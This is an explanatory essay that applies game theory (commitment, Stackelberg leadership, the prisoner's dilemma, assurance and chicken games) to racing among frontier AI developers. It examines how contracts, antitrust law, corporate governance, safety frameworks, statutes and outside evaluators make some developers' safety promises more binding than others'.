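# Commitment and cooperation among frontier AI developers with unequal power to bind themselves

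## What commitment means in a race between AI developers

In game theory, a player makes a commitment by removing or penalising some of its own later options so that others can predict what it will do. Commitment matters when a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI systems, considers slowing down or taking costly precautions. Its competitors may follow, carry on as before, or speed up to take advantage, depending partly on whether they believe its promise. Developers differ in their ability to make believable promises. One company may face penalties under a contract or law, or from its board, if it breaks its word, while a rival may lack such constraints or not want them.

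Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discussed the problem in January 2026 at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did and said he wished Hassabis were right. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get. On another panel, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

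Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Like Transformer, they attribute the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" to Amodei. Hassabis says this in the transcripts from the World Economic Forum and the newsletter A Letter a Day. The error changes little, since Amodei had said much the same a few minutes earlier. When Amodei spoke of enforcement, he meant that nobody could enforce a promise by rivals abroad. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

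### Commitment and credibility

Neither man's remarks took any option away from his own company, which could still have sped up. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made the difference between stating an intention and binding oneself to it central to the theory of bargaining. One of his examples is the sale of a house, where both buyer and seller would accept any price within a certain range rather than lose the deal. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than the lowest price in that range, and stands to forfeit a large sum if he does. The seller can now take that price or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse. The bet only works if the seller knows about it, believes it, and has not already bound herself to a higher price.

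A promise is credible when the party that made it will prefer to keep it once the time comes. So a developer needs a commitment only for conduct it will later be tempted to abandon. If taking precautions would be in its interest anyway, it needs at most to make its plans known.

Schelling also treated the power to promise as an asset, since people who cannot bind themselves may suffer for it even when they are sincere. He noted that the legal privileges of a corporation include the "right" to be sued. This right is useful because others would be reluctant to sign a contract with a company that no court could reach. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something the kidnapper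 could expose, or do something shameful in front of him, so that both have a reason to keep quiet.

A developer is bound if it can make a promise that it would be worse off breaking because of a penalty under a contract, corporate governance or the law. It is unbound if nobody can rely on its promises, so that it always does what benefits it most at the time. In the examples below, developer A is bound and developer B is unbound. A commitment asymmetry is a situation in which some players can bind themselves and others cannot.

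### Best responses, equilibrium and moving first

A player's best response is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same time or cannot see each other's choices. In 1934, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed the case in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. The leader works out the follower's best response *r(a)* to each possible action *a*, then picks the action that maximises its own payoff *u(a, r(a))*.

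Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price equals 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm moves first, it does best to produce 6. The other's best response is then 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 against the follower's 9. But once the follower has settled on 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting back to 4.5. If the follower suspects that the leader can still do this, it will not settle on 3, and the leader's advantage disappears. The leader's extra profit therefore depends on its being unable to change its output, so an early announcement that can be withdrawn without penalty is not a first move in Stackelberg's sense.

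Nor does moving first always help. Nobody wants to go first at rock-paper-scissors.

### Three games

Suppose developers A and B each choose between Careful, which means developing with costly precautions, and Fast, which means racing without them. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's. The analysis depends mostly on how the payoffs rank, but their sizes also matter when a developer is unsure what its rival will do.

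| Prisoner's dilemma | B plays Careful | B plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A plays Fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Fast is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer the (3, 3) they would get by being Careful. These payoffs assume that the benefit of leading outweighs the added danger to the leader, and that being left behind is a developer's worst outcome. Because racing always gains A exactly 1, A can credibly promise to be Careful if the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than 1.

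| Assurance game | B plays Careful | B plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A plays Fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, assumes a greater danger. A developer that could take the lead by racing would still prefer a shared safe outcome (a payoff of 4) to winning a dangerous race (3). Being left behind remains the worst result, so a developer that expects its rival to race will race too. There are two equilibria, one where both developers are Careful and one where both are Fast, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a developer should be Careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be Careful.

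| Chicken | B plays Careful | B plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A plays Fast | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, the worst outcome for each developer is that both race. Second place is bearable, perhaps because the runner-up can still sell products or adopt what the winner has built, and most of the danger arises when both cut corners at once. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one developer races and the other holds back, and each developer wants to be the one that races. In the third, each independently chooses to race half the time, so both race a quarter of the time.

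The games come apart most clearly in what a developer gains by choosing Careful over Fast:

| | If the rival is Careful | If the rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −1 |
| Assurance game | +1 | −1 |
| Chicken | −1 | +1 |

Economists call players' choices strategic complements when more caution by one makes caution more worthwhile for the other, as in the assurance game, and strategic substitutes when it makes caution less worthwhile, as in chicken. In this prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains the same amount from being less cautious whatever its rival does.

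### Which game is the AI race?

Much of the formal debate goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

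Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk of *ε* in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams on one fifth, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If enmity between two teams falls by half, the danger disappears. Below full safety, the result has the shape of a prisoner's dilemma: every team would be better off if all took full precautions, since each would keep its 1/*n* chance of winning, and still each shaves its own.

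Information about capability raises the chance of disaster in this model. For the same two teams, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues put that chance at two thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. This result concerns knowledge of who is ahead. It does not cover knowledge of a rival's promises, because the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make promises.

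*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a more recent paper from RAND, models a race between two countries rather than two firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once between a baseline and an accelerated programme, without seeing the other's choice, and exactly one country reaches AGI first. Being first is worth *W* and being second is worth *L*. If both countries make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

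Accelerating alone therefore brings an advantage of (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) but reduces the payoff by *c*. If the advantage is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game whose payoffs rank in the same order as those of the assurance game above. For example, if *W* is 10, *L* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the advantage is 2. Mutual restraint then gives each country a payoff of 6, while accelerating against a baseline rival gives 7 if *c* is 1 and 5 if *c* is 3. The RAND report's title names only one of the two cases. Which case the world is in depends on how large governments believe *c* to be, which the model does not determine.

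Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated version of the choice, in which AGI arrives by chance in some round and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until then. The threat that one breach will end restraint for good can keep both countries restrained, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. For the threat to work, each side must be able to detect a breach.

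They dismiss chicken as unrealistic, which seems too quick. In their model, the full cost arises as soon as one country accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger and has no reason to hold back. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If the numbers above stay the same but the cost is 1 with one racer and 4 with two, the payoffs are 7 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 3 for holding back against a racer, and 2 for a mutual race, which is chicken. Whether chicken is relevant therefore depends on how much danger the second racer adds, which is a factual question.

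Other writers think the danger is too great for the prisoner's dilemma to apply. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a race between states to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which restraint is each side's best response to restraint. This distinction matters to them because they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the order of the payoffs when survival is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue that its advocates overrate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

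*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. It describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy early even though the risk-adjusted expected outcome is negative, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting is worth little. Under the RAND formula, grave danger alone does not rule this out. If second place means ruin, with *L* at −20 instead of 2, the advantage of racing alone rises from 2 to 7.5, and a harm from catastrophe of 3 or even 7 no longer deters anyone. The dispute is therefore about how large two harms are, the harm from a careless race and the harm from losing it, and people who expect AI to be extremely powerful tend to think both are large.

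Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar division for two profit-seeking firms. Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, a slower pace is the only one at high risk, and both are possible in between. The firms in their model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. A company that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier to sustain.

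Executives' public statements cannot show which game AI developers are playing. Transformer described the speakers at Davos as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh argue that at high risk the problem is one of coordination. A wish that everybody would slow down fits both readings, and chicken as well, because in all three games each player prefers mutual caution to a mutual race. A coordination problem differs from the other two in that a developer would stop racing if it were certain its rivals had stopped. A developer that would keep racing has good reason not to say so.

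Rivals may also disagree about the stakes. Suppose that A puts the catastrophe cost at 3 in the RAND example and B puts it at 1. A would hold back if B did, but B would race whatever A did, and A, knowing this, would race too. Different decisions may also involve different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on game theory, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken. A promise about how fast to train the next model could then have different effects from a promise about how to test it.

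Armstrong and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, assume that all players have the same payoffs and that none can make a binding promise. Amodei's remark at Davos describes a less equal situation, in which some competitors might be held to an agreement and others could not. To see what this changes, suppose that A can bind itself and B cannot. B sees A's promise, believes it, and then chooses whatever gives B the highest payoff.

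## What makes a developer's promise binding, and who can make one

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty greater than 1 makes A's promise credible, provided that A is certain to pay it. In practice, somebody has to notice the breach and then succeed in punishing it. Suppose the chance of detection is *d*, the chance that enforcement then succeeds is *k*, and the penalty is *F*. By breaking its word, A expects to lose

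*d* × *k* × *F*.

If both chances are one half, the penalty must be greater than 4 to deter a gain of 1. A may also be able to rewrite the promise lawfully, at a loss of *r*, and then race. In that case it would never lose more than *r*, however large the penalty. The promise therefore holds only if the expected penalty and *r* are each greater than what A would gain by racing.

A rival deciding how far to trust a developer's promise needs to know who can enforce it, what the developer would lose by breaking it, who can revise it and who can see a breach. It also matters which developers could make such a promise, because a commitment device available to only one of them creates a commitment asymmetry.

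### Contracts and antitrust law

Any developer that a court can reach can sign a contract, but it is hard to find the right party to sign it with. Courts normally award the loss that a breach caused the other party, and a customer may lose nothing if the developer skips promised precautions and delivers a better model sooner. The contract could set a large fixed payment for a breach, but American courts treat a sum far out of proportion to the expected loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The parties can also amend the contract whenever both agree, and a customer waiting for the next model has good reason to agree. A supplier of chips or computing power would be no more suitable, since it earns more when the developer trains more.

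A contract works best when the other party wants the precaution itself. Rivals do, because in all three games above each developer is better off if the other is Careful. But antitrust law limits what rivals may promise each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing and many agreements to limit output, without considering whether they had any benefits. The penalties include criminal fines and triple damages, and a court will not enforce an illegal agreement. If A and B contract to train their models more slowly, the contract may be unenforceable and both may be sued.

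Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists possible forms of cooperation, including joint safety tests, shared incident reports, pooled computing power for safety work, and an agreement to pause development if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. The pause would do the most to slow a race, but it is also among the most exposed to legal challenge because, unlike joint tests, it limits each company's freedom to decide what to build and when.

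Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter cooperation that the law would allow. He quotes Anthropic's 2024 request to the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are permissible. In December of that year, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not stop A from slowing down on its own. An offer to slow down if others do is less clearly legally safe. In 2006, the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told financial analysts on a call the terms on which it would stop competing with its only rival on price. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. An offer to take safety precautions differs from an offer to raise prices, but a developer's lawyers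 would notice that both depend on how rivals respond.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different positions on how much AI companies need government help to act on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework but said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

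The two positions are compatible. Altman is right that nothing in antitrust law prevents OpenAI from testing its models longer or admitting outside evaluators. Amodei is warning about a joint limit on speed, which Altman did not say would be lawful. The disagreement matters mostly for what each company can be expected to do while no antitrust exemption exists. The lack of an exemption is a serious obstacle if each company will slow down only alongside the others, but it is a poor excuse for waiting if most of the benefit comes from precautions that a company can take alone.

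An antitrust exemption would also carry risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told Amodei that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere would presumably be outside the group, but competition authorities share his concern. Companies allowed to agree on limits to dangerous training could use the same meetings to restrict competition.

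### Corporate governance

A company can also change who makes its decisions. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the corporation's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty allows directors to give up profit for safety but seldom forces them to. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over the balance, and they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

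Shareholders can also vote to give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024.

Anthropic's second safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects some of the directors, and Anthropic designed it to elect a majority eventually, but it has no power over particular decisions. Under an earlier rule quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the company's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees could therefore object to a weaker policy and, over time, replace the directors who voted for it, but they could not block its adoption. Anthropic also said in 2023 that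 a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders a larger role. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the restructuring. On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release.

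OpenAI's undertakings are harder to revise than a policy a board has adopted on its own, because two public officials can object. But they depend on the officials and the committee knowing enough to act and wanting to. The committee has express power to halt a release, but it is not entirely clear whether it can halt training or internal use, where much of a race takes place. A rival therefore learns less from this power about whether OpenAI will slow its next training run than a customer learns about whether a product is safe.

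At the other extreme, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Whatever internal restraint he sets up, he can later remove.

### Published safety frameworks

Most of frontier developers' promises are in documents they wrote themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify dangerous capabilities and respond to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by then on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. The overall score gives equal weight to four subjects.

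| Scores in per cent | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

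The last row describes an imaginary company that adopts the best provision on each point from the twelve frameworks. It would score three times the median, so the limits of what a company could promise do not fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy long-established practices such as risk committees and internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit.

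Aviation had decades to develop its standards. The scores are also a poor guide to how safe each company is, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and an AI developer may do more in private than it writes down. They scored whether a provision was present, not how good it was, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. But the scores do show how much a rival could predict from reading a company's framework, which is what matters here.

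Developers' safety frameworks do not bind them very much. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing a pause in development. A developer that promises only to consider a pause keeps its promise by considering one, so there is no breach for anyone to detect if it carries on. OpenAI's framework reserves all final decisions to its leadership, "including accepting residual risks", and its leaders can decide without its internal safety advisers. The version of Anthropic's policy that the study assessed left "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Several companies also allow themselves to relax precautions if competitors lack them.

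Two companies weakened their frameworks during the study, and neither gave a clear reason. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. It also changed "would" to "may" throughout, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it may do so. Google DeepMind had described one danger threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration from the pace of 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x". The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Outsiders cannot tell whether either company's practices changed along with the wording.

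In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. The explanation makes the company's reasons easier to judge, but it doesn't change the effect on a rival that had relied on the promise.

Companies do not always keep their written commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The omission drew some criticism. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six systems of AI governance, from sentencing software in American courts to the EU's AI Act, and finds that developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest design. He includes them because, in practice, they govern the most capable systems.

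A company can restrain itself without any framework. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals could respond to the delay, but it gave them no assurance that Anthropic would also delay the model after that.

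### Statements to investors

Securities law can punish some broken promises as false statements. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5, the general American rule against securities fraud, must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. But when a company first sells shares to the public, it is liable for a materially false prospectus even if the error was innocent. These rules have begun to matter for AI developers. In November 2026, Amodei spoke at Nasdaq's offices ahead of Anthropic's expected listing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

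But liability depends on whether a statement was true when the company made it. If A tells investors in January that it plans to delay its next model and changes its mind in March, it has not lied. A prospectus can also warn that safety policies may change. Investors can recover only their losses, and abandoning a costly precaution may well raise the share price. Investor liability therefore gives some weight to claims of fact, such as a claim that outsiders have tested a model, but little to promises about future conduct.

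### Statute

A law can penalize the conduct itself, and the developer cannot repeal it. As of late 2026, three laws targeted the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Whom the main duties cover | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the EU market, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
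| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
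| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by ignoring its own framework. But a $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that the main duties cover. Penalties for several violations could add up, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In the terms used above, both *F* and *r* are low. The law does more to expose a change of policy than to prevent it, and developers can comply most easily by keeping their frameworks vague.

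The European fine comes to about eleven days' revenue, but the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Losing European customers would hurt a company far more than the fine. The Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk, so a company cannot escape it by rewriting its own policy, although it has much freedom in how it complies.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain subject to the Act and have to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese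 developers.

Legislators can still revise the laws they have enacted, and Congress could override the state laws. Amodei has argued that any federal law should leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A strong federal law looks difficult to pass for now. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

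### Who falls outside the law

The revenue threshold spares small companies, but a company with little revenue can still be highly capable. Investors valued the American start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product to sell. If such a company trained a very large model, SB 53 would require it to disclose some information but not to publish a safety framework.

Thresholds for computing power leave a different gap, because a developer can reach the frontier's neighbourhood with fewer operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

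6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Later models have probably used more, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But a threshold measured in operations becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient.

Whether a promise is binding also depends on jurisdiction. American and European laws can apply to a foreign company that offers its models there, but a regulator has little power over a company with no assets or staff within its reach. The Chinese state could bind DeepSeek if it wanted to, but American rivals might still not regard the company as bound, because they would find it hard to check whether it was complying and no foreign court could make Beijing keep enforcing the commitment.

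Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it. The EU's exemptions for open models do not extend to those with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of such a model does not remove the developer's legal duties. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, but this remedy fails once the weights are public because copies on other people's machines will keep working. A developer therefore cannot credibly promise to restrict a model after publishing its weights.

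### Embedded evaluators

For any of these devices to work, somebody has to notice a breach. Much of the evidence, such as how much computing power a training run used, is inside the company, which has commercial reasons to keep it there. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

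Anthropic's evaluators began work the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

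Rivals learn only what the evaluators may publish, so the terms of publication matter as much as access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they conceal. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
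| 2 | More information | Needs no approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If a reviewer needs the company's approval to publish, outsiders can't tell whether its silence means it found no problems. METR's silence would be more reassuring because it is free to complain publicly.

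This is a real advance on the frameworks of 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

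Evaluators raise *d*, the chance that somebody detects a breach, but do little about the rest. Rost uses an account of accountability in which a body must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences. METR can observe conduct and, through its reports, go some way towards demanding a justification. If it found that Anthropic had broken a promise to delay a model, the consequences would depend on how customers, staff, regulators and competitors reacted to the news.

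Anthropic selects its own evaluators. It says they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may still be tempted to be lenient. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that such auditing would be "company-controlled" until companies had settled and published what they were committing to. A law requiring access would remove this problem, and Amodei (2026) asks for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For now, Anthropic's arrangement with METR adds more credibility to the company's account of its current conduct than to its statements about what it will do later.

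### What each developer can bind itself to

The table below applies these tests to six developers as of late 2026. The middle column contains documented facts. The last column contains inferences, which assume that a company will use whatever freedom its documents allow.

| Developer | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; Trust elects directors; framework scored 34%; signed the whole EU Code; METR staff work inside the company | Can make its disclosures believable and a reversal visible; a promise to slow down still depends on its management and board |
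| OpenAI | Foundation appoints directors; safety committee can halt a release; undertakings to two attorneys general; framework scored 33%; signed the whole EU Code | Has the strongest outside check on releases; a promise about the pace of training is less secure |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet; framework scored 20% and no longer names its oversight councils; signed the whole EU Code | Bound mainly by European law; its parent company could overrule internal restraint |
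| Meta | Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes; framework scored 21%; refused the EU Code but remains subject to the Act | Bound by law alone, and least where it has published a model's weights |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Gave up benefit status; weakened its framework, which scored 16%; signed one chapter of the EU Code | Could bind itself by contract or law but has shown little wish to |
| DeepSeek | Publishes model weights; did not sign the Seoul commitments; had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues wrote | Unbound from the viewpoint of American rivals, though the Chinese state could restrain it |

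## When one developer binds itself whatever the others do

An unconditional commitment is a promise to act in one way whatever rivals do. Suppose that A binds itself to be Careful. B then only has to compare what it would get by being Careful with what it would get by racing, given that A is Careful.

| | B's payoff from Careful | B's payoff from Fast | Result (A, B) | Equilibria without the promise |
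|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 or 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 or 1, 4 or an average of 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, B races whether or not A promises not to. The promise leaves A with 0 instead of 1, and B with 4 instead of 1. A company that cares only about these payoffs would never make it, but one that also cares about outsiders might, since one developer would then race instead of two. The gain in safety depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the RAND model, the full harm arises as soon as one country accelerates, so A's sacrifice would not reduce it.

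The promise works in the assurance game because B's only reason to race was the fear that A would. B now gets its highest payoff by being Careful, so it doesn't matter that nobody can rely on B's own promises. A also gives up very little by making the promise. A is tempted to race only if it expects B to race, and would then gain 1, so a penalty greater than 1 is enough to reassure B. Once B is Careful, A has no reason to break its word and never incurs the penalty.

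In chicken, B races because A has promised not to. A receives 1, its lowest payoff in any of the three equilibria. But the promise prevents both from racing, which would happen a quarter of the time if each chose at random. The public might therefore welcome A's promise even though A's shareholders lose by it.

A third developer can prevent the good result in the assurance game. If being Careful is a developer's best choice only when all the others are Careful, A's promise removes one source of doubt, but B and C still face the same game with each other. Each may race because it is unsure the other will be Careful, and A then falls behind both.

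### How far a rival responds

Developers can be more or less cautious, so it helps to treat caution as a quantity. Let *a* be A's level of caution and *b* be B's, and suppose that B's best response is

*b* = *b*₀ + *m* × *a*.

Here *b*₀ is the caution B would choose if A took none, and *m* is the amount by which B changes its caution when A adds one unit. If A binds itself to one extra unit, total caution changes by 1 + *m*. In response, B adds half a unit of its own if *m* is 0.5 and cuts half a unit if *m* is −0.5. If *m* were below −1, A's restraint would leave the two developers less cautious overall.

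Caution is a strategic complement if *m* is positive and a strategic substitute if it is negative. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; journal version 1985), a paper on firms that compete in several markets. Earlier work had examined how one firm's move changes a potential rival's total profit. *Multimarket Oligopoly* looks instead at how it changes an established rival's marginal profit, the gain from doing a little more. The same distinction applies here because A's caution benefits B in all three games but gives B more reason to be cautious only in the assurance game.

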